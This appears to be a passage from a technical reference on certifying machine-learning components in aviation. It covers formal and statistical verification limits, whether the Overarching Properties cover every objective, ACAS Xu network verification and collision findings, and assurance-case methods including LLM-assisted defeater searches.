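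If the values may change by up to 0.3, the same method gives a lower limit of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which is too low to prove the property, but the score never actually falls below 0.2 in this larger region. The calculated limit is too low because the method combines the worst cases for the two terms, which cannot occur together. Delseny and colleagues describe practical methods with the same limitation. Everything these methods prove is true, but they fail to prove some true statements.

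Exact methods avoid this but require a lot of computation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) considers them intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons and favours statistical certification instead. It also objects that they require access to the network's weights. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider evaluating a commercial model, but less so in aviation, where the applicant must supply the evidence.

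A logical guarantee for the runway detector would also need a mathematically definable region, such as "all images in which no pixel changes by more than 1%." No one can define "all images of this runway in rain" that way.

Safety engineers can't use a model's statistical results directly, because models have error rates per image and safety rules limit failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a system that misses one pedestrian in a thousand. In a city where it encounters one pedestrian a minute, it fails about once every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one encounter an hour, the same system fails about once every 1,000 hours.

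Statistical learning theory limits how far a model's error rate in service can differ from its error rate on the training data. The limit is roughly √(V/N), where V measures the complexity of the model and N is the number of training examples. Delseny and colleagues calculate that for V = 10⁵, a plausible value for a deep network, reducing this limit to 10⁻⁵ would take around 10¹⁵ examples. Researchers have proved tighter limits in some cases, but in 2021 the group saw no practical way to link errors on a data set to errors in service.

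*DEM* (2024) proposed a statistical method for aerospace, intended to show with 99% confidence that the probability of unexpected behaviour is below a threshold set by the user. Earlier proposals for certifying neural networks had gone no higher than level C, and certification at level A was still a hope for the future.

### Comparisons with technology already in service

Aviation already accepts some technology that is statistical or partly opaque, so Delseny and colleagues examined whether the methods used to approve it could work for machine learning. A Kalman filter, for example, estimates an aircraft's position by combining predictions with noisy measurements. As with a learned component, correct code is not enough, because the estimate also depends on data and on assumptions about the noise. The standard DO-229 specifies in detail how to test such filters for satellite navigation.

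It can do so because a filter has few inputs and engineers have good models of satellite errors, gravity and the ionosphere. Nobody has a comparable model of everything a camera may see on an approach. Following this precedent would also require a separate standard for every function that uses machine learning.

Engineers also use statistics to estimate the longest time a program could take to run on a complex processor. But they support these estimates by analysing the hardware and the software, whose workings they partly understand. They can learn much less from analysing the weights of a neural network.

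The processors are so complex that their buyers treat them partly as black boxes. Confidence in them comes from long and widespread use, a falling number of newly discovered defects, and tests of the software that runs on them. A processor has a precisely defined set of instructions, so experience with it in phones and home appliances is relevant to aircraft. A runway detector does one specialised job in a few aircraft, under conditions that vary much more, so it would take far longer to build up a comparable record.

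Delseny and colleagues thought testing on a massive scale was still worth exploring, because computers can run a network on far more images than flight tests could provide. By the 3/t rule, 3 billion independent images without an error would support an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per image. Processing that many may be feasible, but the applicant would also have to show that the images represent those the camera will capture in service, which more computing power does not help with.

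## Can a set of properties be proved to cover every objective?

Suppose an applicant overcame all these difficulties and proved that a runway detector has every property on an agreed list. An authority that approved the detector on that basis would still be assuming that the list is complete. More tests of the detector could not confirm this assumption, because it is about the list.

### The claim of coverage

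Let O be the set of certification objectives and P₁ to Pₙ the properties on the list. Let K be the assumptions about the world in which the product will operate, such as how accurate altimeters are and how quickly crews react. The list covers the objectives if this implication is true for every product to which it might apply:

K and P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ ⇒ every objective in O

An applicant establishes possession by showing that P₁ to Pₙ are true of one product. Coverage is a claim about all possible products, including those nobody has designed yet, and a single product that has every property when K is true but still fails an objective would refute it. Proving coverage requires ruling out every such counterexample, which can't be done by collecting examples of satisfactory products, however many there are.

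Even if having all the properties guarantees that a product meets every objective, a product may meet the objectives without having them all, so a missing property does not prove that the product is unsafe. The guarantee is also worthless if the properties contradict one another. No product could then have them all, so there could be no counterexample, and the list would "cover" any set of objectives.

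Holloway uses the perfect oracle mentioned earlier, whom he names Quinn, to separate coverage from possession. Quinn promises that an authority can confidently approve any product if he answers yes when asked whether it has each of the three properties. His promise settles coverage, so the authority needs only his three answers to settle possession and does not need to know what the properties mean.

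Holloway calls a set of properties "sufficient" if it covers every objective, and describes sufficiency as an assumption that nobody has conclusively demonstrated. Assuming sufficiency also means assuming that either the text of the properties is unambiguous or every permissible reading of it is sufficient.

### Requirements, specifications and the world

Researchers in software requirements had already faced a smaller version of this problem. Zave and Michael Jackson's *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) explains how requirements, specifications and domain knowledge are related, and gives an exact test for when work on requirements is complete.

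For Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, a requirement is a condition on the environment, as distinct from the machine that engineers are going to build. A specification gives the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Domain knowledge connects the two. If S is the specification, K the domain knowledge and R the requirement, the work is complete when someone can prove R from the other two:

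K, S ⊢ R

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. For the altitude alert, the three parts might be:

- R: a crew that descends too low gets a warning in time to recover.
- S: the computer switches on the alert when the altimeter signal predicts an altitude below the minimum within five seconds.
- K: the altimeter signal matches the true altitude, crews can hear the alert, and they recover within five seconds.

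An engineer can check S by examining the computer alone, but R is about the aircraft and its crew. If crews need eight seconds, K is false, and a computer that meets S does not achieve R.

Coverage has the same form as Zave and Jackson's test, with the properties in place of S and the objectives in place of R. It is harder to prove because their test concerns one machine in one environment, while a general list of properties has to work for altitude alerts, runway detectors and products that do not exist yet, each of which depends on different facts about the world.

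Even a proof for one machine depends on informal explanations of its terms. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary drawn from the 1997 paper, distinguishes definitions, which explain formal terms using other terms, from designations, which explain in ordinary language what terms refer to in the environment. Engineers can define "too low" in terms of altitude, but someone must still explain whether "altitude" means height above the sea or above the ground. If the software team and the safety assessors understand it differently, the proof may be valid but concern the wrong quantity.

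### How the implication can fail

No one can prove that a set of properties covers objectives that have not been written down. A certification basis is a finite set of documents, but authorities can add special conditions for a novel product after industry and regulators have agreed on the properties. Some existing objectives are also open-ended. For example, Section 25.1309 requires equipment to perform as intended, so what counts as compliance depends on each product's intended function.

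An objective may be missing because nobody has thought of the hazard behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions between components that all work as required. Their examples include the loss of Air France flight 447 and the 737 MAX accidents. They think such failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, so that the analysis leaves out the people and organisations around it. AI makes this mistake easier, because it can take over work that used to need human language or judgement and so becomes more deeply involved with its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that applied Systems Theoretic Process Analysis to two such systems, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for recognising faces in criminal justice,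 and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

A system may also lack a required property even when each of its components has the properties required of it. Suppose a warning must reach the crew within five seconds of a dangerous descent. The signal passes through a sensor, a computer and a display, each of which must respond within two seconds. All three could meet that limit and the warning could still take six seconds. A list of properties for individual components cannot rule this out unless it also covers how the components combine.

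If K is false, a proof of coverage remains valid but does not apply to the real world. For example, Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly counteract an unwanted activation of MCAS. *Assumption Management in Complex Human Spaceflight*, a NASA paper on the Artemis programme, argues that managing assumptions should be a formal safety discipline. In Artemis, government agencies, companies and international partners depend on one another's systems, which mature at different times, so one organisation's assumption may depend on what another does later.

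Finally, a formal property may guarantee less than its informal description suggests. Suppose a proof shows that a runway detector's answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1%. This does not show that the detector can "cope with rain", because heavy rain changes many pixels by far more than that.

### The case for the Overarching Properties

Holloway offers several reasons for thinking that the Overarching Properties are sufficient, or close to it. One is the informal argument with the oracle, which is valid but relies on Quinn's promise that the three properties are enough. It shows what an authority could do if the properties were sufficient, so it cannot be evidence that they are.

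He also mentions some incomplete but promising attempts to formalise an argument. The wording of the properties suggests how such an argument might go:

1. By definition, the desired behaviour includes everything that the regulations and the safety assessment require.
2. If the product has Intent, the written record contains all of this correctly.
3. If the product has Correctness, it behaves as the record requires under foreseeable conditions.
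4. The product therefore does what the regulations and the safety assessment require under those conditions.
5. If the product has Innocuity, its remaining parts do not compromise the safety assessment.

This comes close to a proof of coverage, but mostly because the first step includes the objectives in the definition of desired behaviour. As part of showing Intent, the applicant still has to find every objective, interpret it for the product and record it.

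Holloway also points out that nobody has proved the existing standards sufficient in the abstract either. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of DO-178C supports this, since they could find no stated reason for many of its steps. The existing standards do have a long record of what Holloway calls "practical sufficiency", and he suggests that the Overarching Properties may not need more than that. It would therefore be unfair to reject the Overarching Properties merely because there is no proof, but the comparison does not show that they are sufficient in practice.

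Wasson and Holloway describe the properties as a generalisation of decades of actual practice. This suggests that they might inherit some of the old standards' record, but only if they capture whatever made the practice work. MC/DC is a reason to doubt that they do. Rushby pointed out that it has benefits beyond its obvious purpose of thorough testing, and someone who generalised from that purpose alone would lose them. Experienced companies, accident investigations and tests of complete aircraft also contributed to the record, none of which is a property of a product.

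### Why a counterexample is hard to find

Holloway's remaining evidence comes from a challenge to sceptics. From the public workshop in 2016 onwards, people who doubted that the three properties were sufficient were invited to describe an imaginable product that has all three and also a flaw that should prevent its approval. By July 2019 nobody had done so. Holloway considers this suggestive, though not proof, and consistent with how scientists evaluate most hypotheses.

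A hypothesis gains support when it passes tests that it could have failed. We can judge how severe this test was by looking at some flaws that a sceptic might propose and how a defender could reply.

| Proposed flaw | Available reply |
|---|---|
| The product breaks a regulation | Either the record omits the regulation, so the product lacks Intent, or the product departs from the record, so it lacks Correctness |
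| The product has no protection against a hazard that the safety assessors identified | The same reply, because the record must include whatever the safety assessment requires |
| A leftover module disturbs the autopilot | The product lacks Innocuity |
| Nobody realised that crews need eight seconds to recover | The scheme assumes that stakeholders know enough to express what they need |
| The safety assessors misjudged how pilots would react | The scheme does not cover the work of performing the assessment |

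The first three replies support the properties, which do exclude these products. They also show that the challenge can expose an incomplete list. If the list had contained only Intent and Correctness, the leftover module would have been a counterexample. So the failure to find a counterexample to the full list is some evidence that the three properties leave no obvious gap of this kind.

The last two replies differ in placing the flaw outside the scheme. The alert that gives five seconds' warning when nobody knows that crews need eight does not refute coverage, because K includes the assumption about stakeholders' knowledge, which is false here. To refute coverage, a sceptic must therefore find a dangerous flaw in a product whose stakeholders knew enough, whose safety assessment was sound and whose record was complete, and few dangerous flaws meet those conditions.

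The properties may still not cover how required parts behave in unforeseen conditions. Correctness applies under foreseeable operating conditions, which means known ones, and Innocuity applies to parts that the record does not require. Suppose a runway detector behaves correctly in every known condition but, when given a kind of image that nobody foresaw, reports a runway in the wrong place with high confidence. The network is a required part, so on a literal reading this violates neither property. An authority could still reasonably refuse a detector with no protection against unfamiliar images, because everyone knows that some will turn up even if nobody can list them.

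Daw and Holloway would consider inputs beyond the tested range under Innocuity, although this seems to stretch its wording. A defender could also argue that a sound safety assessment would have required some protection, making that protection part of Intent. But these readings would lead people to look for different evidence, and Holloway's assumption requires every permissible reading to be sufficient.

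Writing in 2025, six years after the properties took their present form, Daw and Holloway still describe them as a sufficient set and report neither a proof nor a counterexample. They also discourage defining the properties mathematically to automate assurance cases, at least for technologies where nobody has yet agreed on acceptable means of compliance. In their view, applicants and authorities first need to work through the reasoning by hand to find its weaknesses. This is sensible advice for building arguments, but it makes an early formal proof of coverage less likely.

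Holloway expects that only real or realistic projects could reveal any remaining insufficiency in the three properties. Even those projects might not settle whether the properties are sufficient, because after an accident investigators would probably find something that the record should have contained, and a defender of the properties could then conclude that the product had never truly possessed Intent. The more practical question for a regulator is whether products that competent people have judged to have the three properties turn out to be safe, and experience in service could show that they are not.

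### Abstract and concrete lists

An approval based on properties needs two inferences, one from the evidence to the properties and one from the properties to the objectives:

evidence ⇒ P₁ … Pₙ ⇒ O

A list whose only property is "the product meets every objective in O" would certainly cover every objective, but showing that a product has that property would be the whole work of certification. The Overarching Properties are close to this extreme. They do divide the work usefully, because a missing requirement, a faulty calculation and a leftover module require different kinds of investigation. But most of the difficulty lies in the first inference, that the product has the properties.

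When the listed properties are concrete, most of the difficulty lies in showing that they cover every objective. A computer may be able to prove that a network satisfies a precise statement about its inputs and outputs, but such statements cover only what somebody thought to write down. The qualities that Delseny's group listed, such as robustness and explainability, fall somewhere between precise statements and very general ones, and the group did not claim that they were sufficient. Daw and Holloway make a similar point about computer security. A system can have the standard security properties of availability, integrity and confidentiality without behaving as anyone intended.

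Engineers can add properties to a concrete list whenever they notice a gap, but somebody has to know about an objective before writing a property for it. The early neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, show how large the remaining gap can be even when researchers have chosen sensible properties and checked them rigorously.

### Ten properties of a collision avoidance system

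The networks are small enough to study exhaustively. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 of them, each with six hidden layers and 300 computing units in total. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. That network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The options are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary.

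Each unit calculates max(0, x), like those in the tiny runway network described earlier, so it either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Checking every combination of these two states could require solving 2³⁰⁰ problems. Reluplex instead searches for an input that violates the property. It lets the numbers be temporarily inconsistent, repairs them step by step, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs to the same unit keep failing. If it completes the search without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the region.

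Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, which they labelled φ₁ to φ₁₀. Some apply to most of the networks and others to only one.

| Property | Situation | Required result | Networks tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41; timed out on 4 |
| φ₂ | Same as φ₁ | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 36 | Held on 1; failed on 35 |
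| φ₃ | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Some turn | 42 | Held on all |
| φ₄ | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower | Some turn | 42 | Held on all |
| φ₅ | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | 1 | Held |
| φ₆ | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| φ₇ | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| φ₈ | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed |
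| φ₉ | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | Strong left turn | 1 | Held |
| φ₁₀ | Intruder far away, previous advice "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

Of the 171 combinations of a property and a network, the property held in 130 and failed in 36, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other 5. Six properties held on every network tested, but four of them concerned a single network. The study did not prove φ₇, the property mentioned near the start of this reference, that the network gives no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this did not strictly guarantee the results.

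The two properties that failed led to different conclusions. For φ₈, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the researchers expected to correct this by retraining. φ₂ was stricter than what people wanted, and the researchers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn when the intruder is already far away.

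Other properties are weaker than they sound. A network that gives "clear of conflict" a score of at most 1,500 may still give different advice, because another score may be lower. φ₃ requires a turn but does not specify the direction, and it applies only when the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn, which changes the heading by three degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time, so a network can satisfy φ₃ and still give its advice far too late.

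These were reasonable choices for testing a new verification method. The researchers wanted to know whether the networks gave consistent advice and avoided unnecessary turns, and they left for future work the question of whether following the advice would prevent collisions. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the technique could verify real networks. This is a fair conclusion, because it concerns whether a computer can check that a network has the stated properties.

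### Adding the motion of the aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns one run of one network, but a real encounter involves a sequence of runs. The network advises a turn, the aircraft moves, and its new position becomes part of the next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses this whole loop.

The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the unmanned aircraft followed all advice exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Each encounter began with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range. The system failed if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, which is known as a near mid-air collision.

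Bak and Tran worked backwards from such collisions. They divided the possible collision states into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advice and vertical motion. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this for each earlier second. If no positions remained, no encounter could end in that group of collisions. If the remaining positions reached beyond the system's range, they had found a possible route from a safe start to a collision.

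They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the networks, so that there were only finitely many inputs to try. Any route they found might be a product of the rounding, so they replayed it with the original networks. Within about a minute they found near mid-air collisions that the original networks also failed to avoid.

In one case, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the unmanned aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, a faster intruder was approaching from behind. The unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system's advice turned it back and caused the collision.

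Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, but Bak and Tran also found one, after 159 seconds, with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder crossed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle given to the network jumps from −π to π even though the physical situation hardly changes. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

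Random simulation was much less effective at finding such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of about 17 near mid-air collisions per batch. For encounters with shrinking vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. An earlier evaluation of the prototype had also used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but drew them from models of real manoeuvres and included sensor errors.

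### The objective that the ten properties missed

The missing objective was to keep the aircraft apart throughout an encounter, which is the purpose of the system. All ten properties describe single pieces of advice and none describes how an aircraft moves, so they cannot by themselves establish that a series of turns will take it to safety.

The prototype does not have all ten properties, so it is not itself a counterexample to the claim that together they prevent collisions, but it could easily be made into one. In Bak and Tran's simulated collisions at the same altitude, the unmanned aircraft never flew faster than about 452 feet per second. φ₁ and φ₂ apply only at 1,145 feet per second or more, and φ₇ and φ₈ concern networks that are not used when the aircraft are at the same altitude. An engineer could therefore correct the advice wherever these four properties fail or remain in doubt,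 without changing any of the advice that led to those collisions. The corrected system would have all ten properties, and the aircraft would still collide.

How serious this is depends on how the objective is stated. Developers often evaluate collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system that sometimes turned an aircraft into danger could still do well by that measure if it prevented many more collisions than it caused. If the objective is that the system must never cause a collision, the encounter with the faster intruder from behind is enough to show that the prototype fails.

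The Overarching Properties would lead to the right verdict on the prototype. If stakeholders want an aircraft to avoid collisions under the assumed conditions, the record must include that goal, and a system that collides under those conditions lacks Correctness. But the three properties would not have led an engineer to the collision at 390 feet per second. Finding it took a model of the aircraft's motion and a method for searching more than a million groups of states. An applicant who relied on simulation alone might have sincerely but wrongly concluded that the system had Correctness.

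These findings have limited application to real aircraft because the networks were early experimental prototypes, and no authority had approved them on the basis of the ten properties. Bak and Tran did not test the original lookup table or any later version of ACAS Xu. They thought some of the failures might be correctable, for example by extending the system's range so that a slow aircraft could begin its turn earlier. The simulations sampled speeds and directions evenly, so the collision rates do not indicate how often such encounters would occur in real traffic.

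Bak and Tran proved a limited form of coverage for one objective. When they restricted the unmanned aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, their method took about 32 minutes to prove that no encounter could end in a near mid-air collision. The objective was precise, the assumptions about the world were equations of motion, and a computer could enumerate the networks' behaviour. But the proof applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, and to less than a fifth of the speed range for which the system was designed. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision with the original networks. The proof also depends on the intruder never turning, so an authority would have to decide whether that is true of the airspace where the aircraft will fly before relying on the proof.

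## How can the case for coverage be strengthened?

Few objectives allow the kind of proof Bak and Tran gave for collision avoidance. Anyone who proposes a general list of properties has to rely on weaker methods, which can reveal omissions or give some reason to think that few remain. These methods catch different kinds of omission, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

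### Mapping the list to an accepted standard

Engineers can draw on the credibility of a standard such as DO-178C by listing its objectives and writing beside each one the property that would ensure it. For the altitude alert, they would write Correctness beside the objective that the executable code must comply with the high-level requirements. An empty row may mean that a property is missing. It may also mean that the objective is not about the product, as with the control of problem reports, in which case engineers have to account for it elsewhere, for instance in a constraint on the evidence.

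If S stands for the standard's objectives, the reasoning has two steps:

P₁ … Pₙ ⇒ S ⇒ O

Engineers can check the first step row by row. The second step is the assumption that the standard is sufficient, and this assumption rests on the standard's record in service. A mapping therefore has the same gaps as the standard. Holloway and Graydon identified one such gap, the standard's reliance on a separate safety process. Even a list that matched DO-178C perfectly would not show whether five seconds' warning is long enough.

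A mapping can also lose something the standard provides. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, distinguish a claim about something measured, such as "the tests achieved MC/DC", from a claim about something useful, such as "the program has no unreachable code". One measurement can support several useful claims, and engineers who list only the most obvious one will omit the others. Rushby had this worry about replacing MC/DC.

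Software can keep such a mapping up to date. Varadarajan (2024), in *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs*, describes tools that Honeywell and its partners built for DARPA, the American military research agency. The tools attach results about properties to assurance arguments based on DO-178C and on the Overarching Properties. Some properties are general, such as delivering messages in order, and others are specific to the product, such as a drone always ending its flight within range at a chosen point. When a new analysis shows that the design violates a property, the tools add an objection to the argument. This is useful when software changes often, but the tools only work with properties that somebody has already specified. Varadarajan shows how the tools fit together but doesn't show how often mapping reveals a missing property.

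### Making exhaustiveness an explicit claim

Most arguments for coverage divide a large claim into smaller ones, and the division may leave something out. The method Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore requires each division to include a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the subclaims imply the larger claim. If the division is by hazard, the side-claim is that the developers have identified every hazard and considered the hazards separately and in combination.

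The subclaims and the side-claim together must guarantee the parent claim. If they only make it likely, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the reasoning is faulty or that a subclaim is missing.

Take the claim that the altitude alert does not endanger the aircraft. An engineer might divide it like this:

- Subclaim 1: the alert never stays silent when it should sound.
- Subclaim 2: the alert never sounds when it should stay silent.
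- Side-claim: the alert cannot endanger the aircraft in any other way.

Part of the side-claim follows from logic alone. The alert can be wrong in only two ways, by sounding when it should not or by staying silent when it should sound. But the leftover module that sent test messages to the autopilot was dangerous even though the alert sounded exactly when it should. A correct alert might also drown out a more urgent warning. To discover these dangers, an engineer has to know about the aircraft's data network and cockpit, which are not part of the alert's definition.

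The engineer could add a third subclaim, that the alert causes no other danger. The division would then be exhaustive by definition, but the new subclaim would still need the evidence that the side-claim lacked.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting a side-claim about hazards with evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This is process evidence, so even a property-based argument may depend on the quality of a process to support its claim of completeness.

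### Putting a number on completeness

Some researchers try to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method in which confidence in a claim is the assessor's own estimate of the probability that it is true. When subclaims deal with separate hazards, the method weights each one by its share of the risk.

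The figures from one of their examples can be applied to the altitude alert. Suppose that 60% of the risk comes from a missing alert, 30% from a false alert and 10% from other dangers that the team has identified. The assessors are 90%, 95% and 80% confident in the corresponding subclaims. The combined figure is:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

They then multiply this by their confidence in the side-claim that the list of dangers is complete. If that confidence is 99%, the result is 89.6%. If it is only 60%, the result falls to 54.3%, even with good evidence about the listed dangers.

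In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined 12 earlier methods and found that all could give implausible results. In one case, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from about 90% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula would give 0.009%, although they would reject such an argument before calculating anything.

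Graydon and Holloway also complained that the inventors of these methods usually offered an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past projects. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise rely on worked examples. Their formula correctly shows how much depends on the side-claim, but the assessor still has to supply the 99% or the 60%, and nobody can check which is right by counting the hazards missing from a list. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak parts.

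Many practitioners are sceptical even of that. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried Assurance 2.0 on arguments about the most advanced AI models. They hoped the method would allow useful comparisons even if it could not give a reliable absolute figure, and left open whether the result justified the effort. They noted that at most two of the 19 practitioners in a recent study had named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

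### Searching for defeaters

Another method is to search for defeaters, the possible objections that Wasson and Holloway's guide also uses. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. For example, someone could rebut the side-claim about the altitude alert by showing that the alert drowns out another warning, or undercut it by showing that the hazard analysis assumed a different cockpit. The second objection removes a reason for thinking that no hazards are missing, even though it doesn't identify a missing one.

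In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer attaches a defeater, or objection, to the part of the argument it challenges, and that part counts as unsupported until somebody deals with the objection. If the objection is right, the developers change the argument or the product, and if it is wrong, they record why. They may also accept it as a residual doubt if they judge the risk negligible. The search for defeaters can stop when the developers and assessors are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

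This records which objections people have considered, but how much reassurance the absence of further objections gives depends on how thoroughly people searched. Holloway's challenge to find a counterexample to the Overarching Properties has the same limitation. Later readers therefore need to know who searched, how they searched and what they rejected.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that developers handle defeaters in an ad hoc way and document them poorly. They drew up 16 criteria for a good record. For example, it should identify the expertise of the person who raised the objection, the version of the system, the reasons for accepting or dismissing the objection, any remaining risk, and the events that should prompt another review. Their proposed form, the Defeater Card, meets these criteria. They have tried it on two systems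 but have not yet studied whether it helps people find more problems.

### Language models as critics

Searching for defeaters takes time, and engineers tend to overlook faults in their own reasoning, so researchers have used large language models for some of the searching. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, gave GPT-3.5 claims from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. Experts had already found 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. For the drone, it also suggested five plausible defeaters that the experts had not listed, including a bird attack that drains the battery by forcing the drone to dodge.

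GPT-3.5 did worst on defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. An expert had questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not. This weakness matters for coverage because a list of properties is often incomplete when everyone involved has assumed something false. However, GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models available in 2026, so this result does not show what a current model would miss.

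*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two evaluations of a similar method. Reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters and judged only about 5% irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. Eight practitioners also used the method on assurance cases and adopted about 32% of the model's suggestions. In that study, people alone found about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone found about 30%, so using both produced a longer list than using either alone. Viger argues that this is a relatively safe use of a language model, because an invented objection wastes an engineer's time but does not create false confidence.

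*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA report, is the most critical review. It surveyed 14 works and concluded that none had demonstrated that the tools were effective. Many of the test cases came from papers published before the models were trained, so a model might have reproduced its training data. The cases were also much smaller than the evidence for a real aircraft. Graydon and Lehman noted that many published defeaters, such as a loss of power, are ordinary failure conditions that a safety assessment should find anyway. They asked what searching for defeaters adds to that assessment, and whether a checklist of common defeaters would work as well.

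Some of their scepticism came from the view that language models only repeat patterns from their training data, which is hard to reconcile with what current models can do. Their objections to the design of the studies do not depend on that view. A better test would be to hide known flaws in large, unpublished arguments and count how many of them engineers find with and without a model's help.

Any such test needs a reliable way to tell a good defeater from a bad one. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, looked at how two experts had scored the model's defeaters in Viger's project. For each defeater, the experts gave 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it explained what was wrong, where and why. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

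κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the two experts, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest value was for the "why" of defeaters for a car's cruise control, where the experts agreed on 42 out of 75 (56%), slightly less than the 57% expected by chance. Chance agreement was high partly because both experts gave most of these defeaters full marks.

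Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the scoring instead. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how many items of a class the software finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. But they trained it on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike. The software can therefore apply the experts' shared judgements consistently, but its scores are not independent evidence of whether a defeater points to a real danger.

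### Comparing several hazard analyses

A hazard analysis is the usual evidence that a list of dangers is complete, so it matters how much each technique finds. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart identified software safety requirements using fault tree analysis, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers consider each way a component might fail and work out the consequences. STPA was the most effective but took the longest, and fault tree analysis was the least effective. This fits the earlier comparison by Heimdahl's team, but neither result is conclusive, since the experiment had few participants and the earlier comparison covered a single system.

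Even a large study of this kind would only rank the techniques, and the best of them could still miss most of the important hazards. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that a better test of completeness would compare the causes an analysis identified with the hazards people reported over the system's lifetime. Researchers more often compare techniques with each other.

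The overlap between two analyses gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, there are 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 in total. The teams found 26 different hazards between them, so about four remain unfound.

This estimate is valid only if the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams with the same training and checklist will tend to miss the same hazards, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate of how many hazards remain will be too low. Keeping teams apart may not make their mistakes independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who worked separately still made mistakes on the same inputs.

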